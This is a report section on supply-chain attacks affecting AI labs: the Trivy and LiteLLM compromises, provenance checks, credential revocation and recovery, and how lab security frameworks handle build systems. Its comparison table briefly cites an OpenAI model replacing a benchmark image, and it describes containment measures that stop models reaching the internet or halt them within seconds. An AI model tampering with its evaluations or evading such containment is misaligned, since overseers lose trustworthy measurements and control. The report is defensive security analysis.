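Checking provenance would have been effective against attacks that use stolen accounts and keys, which are common. SLSA's example is the Codecov attack, in which someone used leaked credentials to replace a file that users downloaded directly.

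The Mistral result depends on doing the check properly. Patch Day Alert cites a report by the security company Vectra AI that the worm created its own signing keys and attached attestations in Sigstore's format to packages it republished. It was still unclear whether these would have passed a check against Sigstore's public log. They should fail the first step of a full check, because a key the worm has just made doesn't belong to a trusted builder. A tool that only checks whether an attestation exists might accept them.

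The attackers in these results also had no reason to worry about provenance, since few of their victims would have rejected a package without it. If many labs began to check, some attackers would change their methods. An attacker who has taken over a maintainer's GitHub account can start the official workflow instead of uploading a package directly. The workflow will then sign the malicious version, as elementary-data's did, and give it a valid provenance record. Requiring provenance still makes attacks harder.

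SLSA suggests an alert for any package published during a failed workflow run, which would have caught the malicious TanStack packages within minutes. SLSA estimates that this could have cut the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic for detection, since the first public report came half an hour after the first upload. But the alert is easy for a project to set up and wouldn't depend on a stranger noticing the attack. A careful attacker would avoid triggering it by letting the tests pass.

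### What to add to provenance

If the lab requires evidence of two-person **source review** as well as build provenance, an attacker who steals one maintainer's login can't get a malicious commit accepted. This requirement would not have stopped the TanStack attacker, who never changed the project's source.

Independent rebuilding would have exposed the malicious TanStack packages. Another party builds the package from the same source on its own machines, with its own cache, and compares the results. A clean build would not have produced the extra file that each malicious version contained. A lab can rebuild its most important dependencies itself during the cooling-off period, so the comparison adds no further delay.

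Comparing a rebuilt package with the original is simplest when the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always give identical files. Many builds aren't reproducible because they include details such as the build time. Someone then has to work out which differences matter, which can take a while for a large package with compiled GPU code. Rebuilding also can't detect a bad dependency or a bad commit, since both builds would include it. Rebuilders also have to be truly independent. SLSA warns that if they all run the same pipeline software, one flaw could compromise them all.

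According to SLSA, running several in-house rebuilders for private code is likely to be prohibitively expensive. Even if most companies can't afford it, a frontier lab could probably afford a second build platform for the few programs that matter most, such as the software that serves its models and the apps it signs.

Monitoring a package's behavior works regardless of its origin. The isolated test machine with fake credentials, described earlier, would have shown the malware in TanStack's packages searching for keys as soon as someone installed them. Malware that waits a month before acting would pass, so monitoring complements provenance checks but doesn't replace them.

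The lab should expect some failures when it turns the checks on. OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of conference slides, lists missing attestations and signature errors among those that appear immediately, and advises introducing the checks team by team. According to the slides, provenance is good at catching forged files and unexpected builders, but only helps to investigate problems such as suspicious dependencies. Investigation is still a valuable use, because after an incident a lab with provenance records for everything it runs can list the software that came from a particular workflow or commit instead of searching machine by machine.

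### How much of machine learning it covers

Provenance protects an installation only if the package has a record and someone checks it. Outsiders can count the packages with records, because registries that support provenance distribute the records with the packages. Counting the users who check is much harder, because the check often happens on the user's own machine and leaves no public trace. An announcement that a registry supports provenance is therefore weak evidence that its users are safer.

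A lab can measure its own position from its lockfiles. For each package, it needs to know:

- whether the version has provenance
- whether the record matches the official repository and workflow
- whether earlier versions had provenance, if this one doesn't
- what happens on the lab's machines when the check fails.

A package that has always lacked provenance needs another form of protection, such as a longer delay or a rebuild. If a package used to have provenance and a new version lacks it, that version is suspicious, because an attacker publishing from a stolen account would also leave it out. The mirror should hold the version until someone has asked the project why the provenance is missing.

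## Revoking credentials and recovering after a compromise

After a credential leaks, its owner has to revoke every credential the intruder holds and then convince other people that none was missed. This is harder than changing a password because one credential often gives access to a store of others. In 2026, the teams behind Trivy, a security scanner, and LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many companies' AI models, each thought they had dealt with an attack, but attackers broke into both projects again.

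### Trivy's three attacks

Many projects run Trivy in their build jobs to look for known flaws. In late February 2026, attackers used a misconfigured GitHub workflow to steal a privileged token from Aqua Security, which makes Trivy. BoostSecurity writes in *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) that its poutine scanner had identified the vulnerable workflow months earlier. According to Snyk, the attackers used the token on March 1 to delete a long run of past releases and steal more credentials.

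Aqua disclosed the attack that day and began rotating (replacing) its credentials. The attackers returned on March 19. They redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to malicious code, did the same to a companion action that installs Trivy, and published a malicious version of the scanner. The malicious action collected secrets before running the real scan, so the jobs appeared to work normally.

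Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* reproduces the project's advisory, which gives these times:

| What the attackers published or changed | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivy-action, 76 of 77 tags | March 19, 17:43 | March 20, 05:40 | About 12 hours |
| setup-trivy, all 7 tags | March 19, 17:43 | March 19, 21:44 | About 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | March 19, 18:22 | March 19, 21:42 | About 3 hours |
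| Docker images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | March 22, 15:43 | March 23, 01:40 | About 10 hours |

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the containment of the second attack to about 20:38 UTC on March 19. According to the times in the advisory, the main action kept delivering malicious code for another nine hours. Three days later, the attackers used separately stolen credentials to publish the two Docker images, and they also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

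### From Trivy to LiteLLM, Mercor and Meta

LiteLLM ran Trivy as a security check in its pipeline. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame the compromise on three weaknesses: every step shared one environment, the release credentials were stored there as secrets, and the pipeline did not pin Trivy to a version.

On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, less than five days after the second Trivy attack began, someone uploaded the malicious LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed soon after by 1.82.8. Early evidence suggested that the attacker bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded the packages directly with stolen credentials. Aqua had published safe versions and warning signs on March 20, so LiteLLM had about four days in which replacing its PyPI credentials would probably have prevented the uploads.

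LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were exposed for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, but it warns anyone who installed LiteLLM without pinning a version between 10:39 and 16:00. Both can be right, since LiteLLM and PyPI finished deleting the packages by 16:00 and the wider window allows for stray copies. By default, however, the scanning scripts on the same page check only jobs that ran between 08:00 and 12:44, so they miss the last three hours of the warning period.

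Mercor, the AI data contractor, said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. Wired reported in April that Meta, one of its clients, had paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. Neither Meta nor LiteLLM could retrieve anything that thieves had already copied from Mercor. Tom's Hardware traced the unauthorised use of a restricted Anthropic model to the same breach.

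Estimates of the total damage are rough. Ofonagoro (2026) writes in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of CI/CD pipelines. LiteLLM's March accounts describe who might be affected but don't count the victims, so they neither confirm nor contradict this.

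### The key that LiteLLM did not revoke

In the days after the March attack, LiteLLM separated testing from publishing, adopted trusted publishing and began signing its Docker images. The rebuilt pipeline produced a clean version on March 30. These changes addressed the causes of the attack fairly well.

On May 27, a LiteLLM configuration file containing a master key was committed to a public repository. The key gave access to the company's copy of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that propose code changes. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains that the team quickly noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked this one. An attacker used it 136 days later, on October 10.

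The agent platform held the LiteLLM GitHub organisation owner's token, with full permissions. The attacker used it to plant workflows in internal repositories and collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer access.

The attacker then tried to make the release repository fetch its package from somewhere else. The repository's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but that week the company had relaxed the requirement to get fixes out faster, and any two engineers could publish a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

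LiteLLM's pipeline published the malicious version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes malware that stole credentials and installed a backdoor. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00 and had PyPI frozen by 13:23, but removing the Docker images took until 14:20 because staff had to wake the people with access.

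*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Automated jobs account for many downloads of any popular package, so the number of victims is probably much lower.

The owner's token could turn off all of LiteLLM's separate security controls, and Wang concedes that the attacker could have relaxed the office-device rule without help. Wang's later account therefore doesn't support LiteLLM's statement on the day of the attack that the attacker had needed to defeat several independent controls. A lab should count controls as independent only if no single account can disable them all.

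### Cut off access before issuing anything new

Aqua's two explanations of its failed rotation point to different mistakes. In its own account, Aqua attributes the failure to credentials that stayed valid after March 1, which suggests that the inventory was incomplete. The advisory adds that the rotation "was not atomic", meaning the old credentials did not all stop working at once. The rotation took a few days, and the attackers could have used a still-valid token to read the replacements as they arrived.

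Even with a better inventory, a project can fail to remove an intruder if it replaces credentials in the wrong order. Suppose it replaces 20 credentials over three days, and the intruder holds one token that can read the store where the project saves the other 19. If the project replaces that token last, the intruder can copy all 19 replacements and will still have working access after the rotation ends. If the project revokes it first, the intruder can't get any of the replacements that way.

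During an intrusion, the team should stop the workflows, end all sessions, revoke the old credentials together and only then create new ones, from a machine that never touched the affected systems. Credentials that can read or create other credentials should be revoked first. This differs from the order most teams prefer, which is to issue a new credential, check that it works and then revoke the old one so that nothing breaks in between. That order is wrong during an intrusion.

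Locking down systems after a compromise stops work, sometimes for days. In October LiteLLM locked its registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026), dated the day after the Trivy attack, reports that only a few Apache projects used the Trivy action, but the foundation switched off a much wider group of outside actions. That seems excessive for most organisations, but a lab with signing keys in its pipeline would be sensible to do the same and restore actions one by one.

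### List what the pipeline could reach

The list should cover everything the malicious code could have read, even if logs don't show that it did. *CVE-2026-33634*, an NHS cyber alert about Trivy, advises treating any pipeline that ran the malicious code as fully compromised, and on self-hosted runners also resetting credentials stored on the machine's disk. On GitHub's hosted machines the malware read secrets from the memory of the runner program, but on self-hosted machines it searched more than 50 file locations for credentials, including cloud logins, SSH keys and Kubernetes tokens. On a persistent runner, these credentials could belong to jobs that never used Trivy.

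Short-lived credentials belong on the list too. CircleCI's *Reminder* describes a customer whose build ran the malicious Trivy, which stole a temporary pair of AWS credentials that an intruder then used to get into the customer's AWS account. Such credentials expire on their own, but the team still has to find out what the intruder did before then, including whether the intruder created a longer-lasting login.

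Published exposure windows differ. CircleCI tells customers to check builds up to 23:13 UTC on March 19, an hour and a half after the advisory's end time for the scanner. A lab has little to lose by using the widest published window and extending it to when it cleared its own mirrors and caches.

Pinning an action to a commit doesn't always rule out a compromise. Pipelines that pinned trivy-action to a commit from before April 9, 2025 got a safe copy of that action, but that copy called the companion action by a movable tag and so fetched its malicious version.

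LiteLLM's October compromise began in an experimental tool that would not have appeared in an inventory of the project's release pipeline. The team can find such routes by starting from the most powerful accounts and looking for every place that holds one of their tokens.

### Immediate revocation or a grace period

For most credentials the owner should revoke at once, because the disruption falls on the owner. Credentials that users' computers check are harder.

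| Credential | What stops working on revocation | Sensible timing |
|---|---|---|
| Registry or repository token | The project's own releases and automation | At once |
| Cloud key | Internal services that use it | At once for build systems; within hours if customers depend on the service |
| Image-signing key | Users' signature checks, until they switch to the new public key | At once, with the new key announced in more than one place |
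| App-signing certificate | New installations and first launches of genuine apps | At once if anyone has misused it; otherwise after a short period for updates |

OpenAI faced this choice twice in 2026, after the Axios and TanStack attacks, and both times gave Mac users about a month to update.

Revoking the certificate immediately would have made macOS block new copies of the genuine apps too. Some users would have learned to click past the warning, making the next fake app more likely to succeed. But waiting gave a thief, if there was one, a month to use the certificate.

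The delay was reasonable for the Mac apps because Apple's separate notarisation check still protected users and OpenAI had found no misuse. If OpenAI had found even one fake app, it should have revoked the certificate the same day. A company that chooses a grace period therefore needs to search for files signed with the old certificate throughout that period, and should have the revocation request ready to send.

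On Windows, if a trusted service adds a timestamp when a company signs an app, the certificate's issuer can later revoke the certificate from a chosen date and leave earlier signatures valid. But a company that is unsure when the theft happened has to choose an early date and break more of its own releases.

Companies can also prepare before an attack to make revocation less disruptive, by giving each product its own certificate, held by a separate signing job. The certificate exposed in the Axios attack covered several OpenAI apps. With separate certificates, a company might need to revoke only one.

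LiteLLM quickly replaced its image-signing key, on October 23, but says the commit that introduced the new key did not show as verified on GitHub until October 30. For that week, users who checked the commit had less reason than usual to believe that the key came from the company and not from the attacker. On November 15, LiteLLM began signing releases without a stored key.

### Rebuild the machines and check past releases

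Aqua told users to look for the malicious program on developers' computers and remove it. That isn't enough for sensitive work, because the program may have installed other software. It regularly contacted an outside server for instructions, and by March 22 that server was supplying another program. A lab should therefore rebuild an infected computer used for sensitive work from a clean image, along with every persistent runner that executed the bad version.

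Repositories need cleaning as well. LiteLLM deleted about 6,000 open branches in March because an old branch can hold a vulnerable or malicious workflow. Cloud accounts may contain new keys or altered roles like the ones wfx-loot left behind.

After cleaning up, a project must check whether its earlier releases are safe. LiteLLM did this by computing the hash of each published file, scanning the file for signs of the malware and comparing its contents with the matching commit. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, treats a mismatch between source and package as a risk in itself. In the March attack the repository stayed clean and only the uploaded packages were malicious, so comparing the two would have found the problem.

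LiteLLM says it audited every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 on both PyPI and Docker. Its published Docker results go back to 1.78.0, but its PyPI results list only 20 versions, going back to 1.81.3. Veria Labs, an outside security company, separately reviewed the last 20 versions.

The signature date on Trivy 0.69.2 doesn't by itself show that the file predates the intrusion. The advisory shows users how to confirm that this version was signed on March 1, before the March 19 attack, but the attackers had taken their first token in late February. No one has reported a problem with the version, and comparing it with its source would show whether it had been tampered with.

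Trivy's maintainers also had to repair its tags. GitHub treated the attackers' redirected tags as immutable releases, so the maintainers could not reuse the names after deleting them, and they published the original code under new tags that began with "v". Workflows that used the old tags failed until someone edited them, which is better than running the wrong code. Aqua thinks the attackers may have made the malicious tags immutable deliberately. GitHub had shown an "Immutable" badge beside them, which means only that a release can no longer change and gives no assurance about its contents.

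### Telling users in time to act

Users have to replace their own credentials, and they may have only a few hours. After October's LiteLLM release, the attacker was testing which of Amazon's AI models stolen AWS credentials could access within about four and a half hours of the upload. PyPI froze the package about an hour and 45 minutes after the upload, so a user who learned of the compromise then had less than three hours left.

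A first notice only has to list the affected versions, the time window, the kinds of credential to revoke and a safe version to install. After the March 19 attack, Aqua published safe versions on March 20 and an advisory on March 21. Robert, a blogger who stopped recommending Trivy after the attack, calls this early response reasonably fast but notes that the full technical details took 13 days.

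The notice should go out before the investigation ends, even though some of its details will turn out to be wrong. LiteLLM handled this well in October by leaving its early updates online, marking them as partly inaccurate and pointing readers to the final account.

### What would show that a recovery is complete

A long quiet period is poor evidence. Eighteen days passed between Trivy's first rotation and the second attack, and LiteLLM's leaked key sat unused, as far as LiteLLM has reported, for more than four months. Better evidence would include:

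- **A list of every credential the pipeline could reach**, by type, with the time of each revocation and the time the owner issued its replacement. No replacement should predate the last revocation of a credential that could have read it.
- **A test of the old credentials**, in which an outside examiner tries each one and confirms that it fails.
- **Usage logs from the first exposure to the revocation**, kept where the intruder could not change them.
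- **Hashes and comparison results for past releases**, going back to before the intruder's first access, so that other people can repeat the check.
- **A published report by the outside investigators**, including anything they could not determine.

The second item takes the least work and would have mattered most to LiteLLM. Trying the master key once after May 27 would have shown that it still worked. A lab can automate this test for every leaked credential and keep the incident open until every login fails.

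Logs matter for the same reason. LiteLLM dates the attacker's first use of the key to October 10, but the key had been briefly public in May. To rule out earlier unauthorized use, LiteLLM would need the agent platform's logs for all 136 days in between.

Public disclosures usually contain good descriptions of the malware and much less about the owner's own mistakes:

| | Trivy, March | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
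|---|---|---|---|
| First access | Late February, no exact day | The Trivy attack of March 19–20 | October 10, through a key exposed on May 27 |
| Credentials involved | A privileged token and others, without a number | PyPI, GitHub, Docker and related credentials | Three GitHub tokens, plus tokens to several internal systems |
| Why revocation failed or came late | Incomplete and not simultaneous | No explanation of the days between the Trivy warning and the uploads | The team listed the key but did not revoke it; no reason given |
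| Outside help | Sygnia and unnamed auditors | Mandiant and Veria Labs | Trail of Bits, on flaws in the code |

Robert mainly objects that Aqua never explained how many credentials it had missed, or why. Aqua says its commercial products were isolated from the compromised project. This is plausible, since Aqua describes separate build systems and secrets, but Robert found no published outside audit to confirm it, so customers have to rely on Aqua's account.

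In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* (itaysk, 2026), a Trivy maintainer apologised and announced a full credential reset that invalidated all previously issued credentials. Outside experts had investigated, and auditors had reviewed the project's security. One user asked how confident the team was that it had cleaned everything the attackers touched, and whether any areas remained uncertain, but the thread shows no reply.

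## Judging lab security frameworks against these incidents

Most frontier labs publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities they test their models for and which protections they add as those abilities appear. Customers and governments often use these frameworks to judge a lab's security. The frameworks contain little about build systems, so readers have to work out whether a promise about something else, usually model weights, also covers the runners and release jobs.

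The gap is common across the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists nine features that companies' policies share. They include the security of model weights but not the integrity of the software that trains, tests and ships the models.

### RAND's five security levels

Labs mostly describe weight security in terms that come from RAND, a US research organisation. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, define five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a lab at each level can probably stop:

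1. **SL1:** amateurs who spend up to about $1,000 and a few days.
2. **SL2:** professional hackers looking for easy targets, with up to $10,000 and several weeks.
3. **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders, with up to $1 million and several months.
4. **SL4:** routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies, with up to $10 million and about a year.
5. **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with up to $1 billion and several years.

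RAND thought that no lab could reach SL5 at the time, and that getting there would need help from national security agencies.

RAND treats supply chain attacks as one of its main categories of threat, including attacks through outside code that a lab builds into its own software. It most urgently advises labs to keep model weights on a few closely watched systems, cut the number of people with access, and harden the interfaces through which other software uses the model. Under this framework, a build system matters as a possible route to the weights.

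Most of the attacks described so far needed few resources. Khan and Stawinski reached PyTorch's release storage starting from a typo fix, and the May 2026 worm infected whoever installed it. A lab at SL3 should withstand both. The Axios attackers are harder to classify, because researchers link them to North Korea but the malware went to anyone who downloaded the package. If the same group spent a year attacking one lab, the lab would need SL4.

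A RAND level doesn't measure the security of a lab's software releases. If the Axios malware had copied OpenAI's signing certificate, OpenAI's weights would have been as safe as before, and its RAND level would not have changed. An assessor can still use RAND's list of attackers and ask the lab which of them could publish software under the lab's name.

### Anthropic's policy, plans and roadmap

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

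Anthropic's security commitments are easily confused with its recommendations for the industry. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND SL4, but this doesn't describe Anthropic's own systems. Its own plan is protection at least as strong as ASL-3 for the weapons case, and security research projects and central monitoring for automated research. Anthropic justifies the difference by arguing that a lab that stopped alone would leave the least careful developers to set the pace.

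In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come through a jailbreak. That argument is reasonable for weights but less reassuring for a release workflow, where one engineer with broad access could do a lot of harm without touching a model.

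The part of the policy closest to this report's subject is a recommendation for preventing opportunistic theft of weights, which gives "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates" as an example. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI lacked this control on two laptops in May.

#### The 2024 security plans

Anthropic (2026) keeps a much more specific list on its website, which it wrote in October 2024 as a non-binding description of its plans for ASL-3. Several items bear on build systems:

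- scanning all incoming packages and allowing only secure ones
- requiring packages to have provenance metadata, and using frameworks such as SLSA for building and deploying software
- allowing only approved programs to run on employees' computers
- requiring code review for production code and several people's approval for access to weights
- hiring outside testers to simulate attacks, including a compromise of the software supply chain.

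These are good controls, but the incidents show their limits. A provenance requirement would have blocked the malicious Axios version but not TanStack's packages. Restricting employees to approved programs might not stop a malicious JavaScript package, because the package can run inside an approved interpreter. None of the listed controls covers who may start a job on a runner or separates test jobs from release jobs.

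Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and reported more than 100 security controls in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), including two-person authorisation for access to weights, stricter change management, and limits on outgoing bandwidth. Its present policy refers only to "a number of noteworthy security controls" and allows the specifics to change. Anthropic has also stopped listing the controls it would need for future, more capable models because it found such lists too rigid. It now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about safety. This may well improve security thinking, but it gives outsiders fewer items to check.

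#### Dated goals

Anthropic (2026) also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with deadlines. By July 1, 2027, it aims to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements to harden its internal systems against attempts to compromise its weights and training. In October it added platform security and the physical security of data centres to that goal. By January 1, 2027, it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for threats from outsiders, employees and its own models. If the records include build and release jobs, they would help when intruders delete the logs of their own activity, as they did at PyTorch and GitHub.

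Anthropic finished one project on tampering, in which it built a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. It also began signing all its internal token traffic, the stream of text fragments that goes in and out of its models, and the signing has caught one rare, harmless fault. A check like the prototype's could reveal that someone had swapped the weights on a server, which a rule about who may read the weights can't do.

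According to ai.rud.is (2026), a security site, Anthropic acknowledged in its August Risk Report that its offline monitoring doesn't yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it within a day of learning about it from an outside tip.

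### OpenAI's frameworks and its November statement

One of OpenAI's two frameworks, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 28, 2026), explains how the company complies with California and European Union law. Its security chapter covers encryption of unreleased weights, multi-person approval for access, logging, limits on model interfaces, staff screening and outside assessments. Models run in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections by default.

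The chapter names weights, training data and customer data as critical assets but doesn't mention source code, signing keys, build runners or outside packages. Its list of protections is explicitly incomplete, so OpenAI may well have controls for all of these. OpenAI published the document 15 days after disclosing that a malicious package had led to the theft of credentials from its code repositories, but the document doesn't describe any changes the company made in response.

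The older document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High capability threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The April 2025 version lists secure development and the supply chain among its headings for possible security safeguards, which goes further than the governance framework does.

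The Critical rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have crossed the Critical threshold for hacking. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

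In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out protections in three stages: research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

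OpenAI designed these measures to contain its models, but they would also hinder some thieves. Malware like the code in the April versions of PyTorch Lightning has to send stolen credentials somewhere, which it can't do from a training job with no route to the internet. The package could still alter a checkpoint, though, and the 35-second stop helps only after somebody has noticed a problem. Neither measure applies to a signing workflow or an engineer's laptop, where outside packages affected OpenAI in 2026.

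OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, may matter more. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI thinks structured safety documentation should be compulsory before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it treats full safety cases as a goal. This documentation would be a natural place to record which commit, packages and machines a training run uses.

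### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* matches each dangerous capability to a recommended RAND security level. Most start at SL2, while models that could speed up or automate AI research call for SL3 or SL4. The framework also extends safety reviews to large-scale use of such models inside the company. The security levels show which attackers Google means to stop, which is more than many frameworks offer, but readers have to infer that SL4 would involve controlling build systems.

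Under its February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe, limit access to a small number of experts, and protect it against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which is a loose condition. The August 2025 version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* is more specific about attackers. It aims for security that would prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information, which corresponds to roughly SL3 and does not cover the state agencies that would most want to steal a model.

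In 2025 Mistral signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires signatories to write a security framework for any model that poses what the EU calls systemic risk. Mistral's accounts of the May 2026 worm are more useful than that signature for judging its build systems.

### Seven areas compared

The table compares the two most detailed sets of commitments with an incident that tests each of them. "Nothing specific" means that the documents described above contain no commitment on the point, though the company may still have the control.

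| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Incident to test it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner isolation | Isolated environments for training and evaluations; nothing specific on build runners | Isolated environments for models; offline frontier training; nothing specific on build runners | PyTorch, 2023: outsiders' code waited on a persistent runner |
| Release credentials | Nothing specific | Better protection for CI/CD credentials, announced after the Axios attack | OpenAI, 2026: two replacements of signing certificates in two months |
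| Outside packages | Scanning and provenance for every package, in the 2024 plans | A minimum release age and checks on packages' origin, announced after the Axios attack | TanStack, 2026: malware on two OpenAI laptops that lacked those settings |
| Integrity of training code | Code review; hardening of training systems by July 2027 | General controls on development; structured safety documents for training runs | PyTorch Lightning, 2026: malicious code inside a training package |
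| Integrity of evaluations | Isolated environments; central records by January 2027 | Isolated environments; faster stops and alerts | OpenAI, July 2026: a model replaced a benchmark image |
| Weight theft | Two-person access, bandwidth limits, decoy weights | Encryption, approval by several people, monitoring | Anthropic, October 2026: intruders reached business systems but not weights |
| Outside verification | Reviews of Risk Reports, a yearly check of procedures, embedded evaluators | Security audits, penetration tests, embedded assessors | LiteLLM, 2026: nobody tested whether an exposed key still worked |

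Both companies are most specific about weight theft and least specific about release credentials. Yet in publicly known incidents in 2026, attackers repeatedly came close to signing keys, while no lab has reported the theft of a frontier model's weights. This may be partly because the protections for weights work. But a framework written around the worst loss tends to leave out the losses that actually happen, and a tampered coding tool on thousands of developers' machines could also be very damaging.

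### Laws, codes and official guidance

**The EU code of practice** explains how a company can meet its duties under the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to secure the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. Signing is voluntary. The safety and security chapter asks signatories to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The chapter also covers unreleased weights, the interfaces to them, insider threats and assurance. OpenAI organises its own security measures under nearly the same headings, which is probably why its list of measures doesn't include build systems. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

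The Act also affects a lab's customers. Sharma points out that a company using an AI system under its own authority has to document what a supplier's incident meant for its own environment. He says an attack on a supplier's software does not automatically count as a serious incident under the Act.

**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. A training package that altered a checkpoint would be modifying unreleased weights, so a thorough framework ought to explain how the company would prevent that. However, the law sets no minimum standard for the protections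 themselves.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or injury. None of the package attacks or credential thefts in this report would have met that test.

**NIST's secure software framework** is more relevant to these incidents. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes voluntary general practices for developing software securely, and in July 2024 it added a profile for AI models, SP 800-218A, which is also voluntary. The practices include separating and protecting each development environment, protecting code from tampering, and giving users a way to verify a release. The AI profile extends the protection to weights and training data, and is meant for companies that produce models or build systems on them and for organisations that buy those systems.

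*Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023), from the National Security Agency and CISA, addresses this attack path most directly of the four frameworks. It recommends replacing long-lived credentials, giving each job only the access it needs, requiring two people to approve code changes, separating networks and keeping logs. Two-person approval and short-lived credentials would each have blocked part of the 2023 PyTorch route. The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for defence networks and their contractors, and no AI lab has to follow it.

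So the legally binding texts concentrate on weights, and those that explain how to secure a runner are optional. A government could close the gap by requiring the developers covered by SB 53 to also describe how they protect their build and release systems. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI makes the broader request that governments require frontier developers, and the companies that host and deploy models, to secure the systems they control.

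### The charge against evaluations and system cards

After the worm of May 2026, VentureBeat (2026) argued that AI companies test their models thoroughly and leave their release pipelines out. It pointed to four incidents in 50 days:

- a flaw in OpenAI's Codex that let a malicious branch name steal a user's GitHub token
- the malicious LiteLLM releases and the breach at Mercor that followed
- Anthropic's accidental release of Claude Code's source code
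- the TanStack worm, which reached OpenAI and Mistral.

None of these incidents involved an attack on a model. VentureBeat claims that no system card (a lab's published report on a model's abilities and risks), no evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute and no exercise by the testing company Gray Swan has ever covered release pipelines, CI runners or the checks on a package before publication.

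Its account of the Claude Code release is a strong example. The package contained a 59.8-megabyte file that pointed to an archive of about 513,000 lines of source code on Anthropic's storage. A missing line in a configuration file caused the leak, the company's second of this kind in 13 months. A script that rejected unexpectedly large releases would have caught it, but people testing the model's answers would have had no reason to look at the package.

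The article gets some things wrong. It counts three of the four incidents as attacks, but by its own description one of the three, the Codex flaw, was discovered by a researcher, and OpenAI had fixed it by February. It repeats the claim that TanStack's packages had SLSA Build Level 3 provenance, although SLSA rejects it. It also says that no published framework covers flaws like the one in Codex, where a program passes unchecked input to a command, but NIST's practices have included input validation for years. Finally, it suggests that labs consistently fund only model testing, but four incidents aren't enough to show what a company spends on security.

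The central claim is largely right, though it partly amounts to criticizing evaluations for not being security audits. An evaluation measures what a model can do, and a security audit is the usual place to examine a build system. A lab could keep the two separate and do both well.

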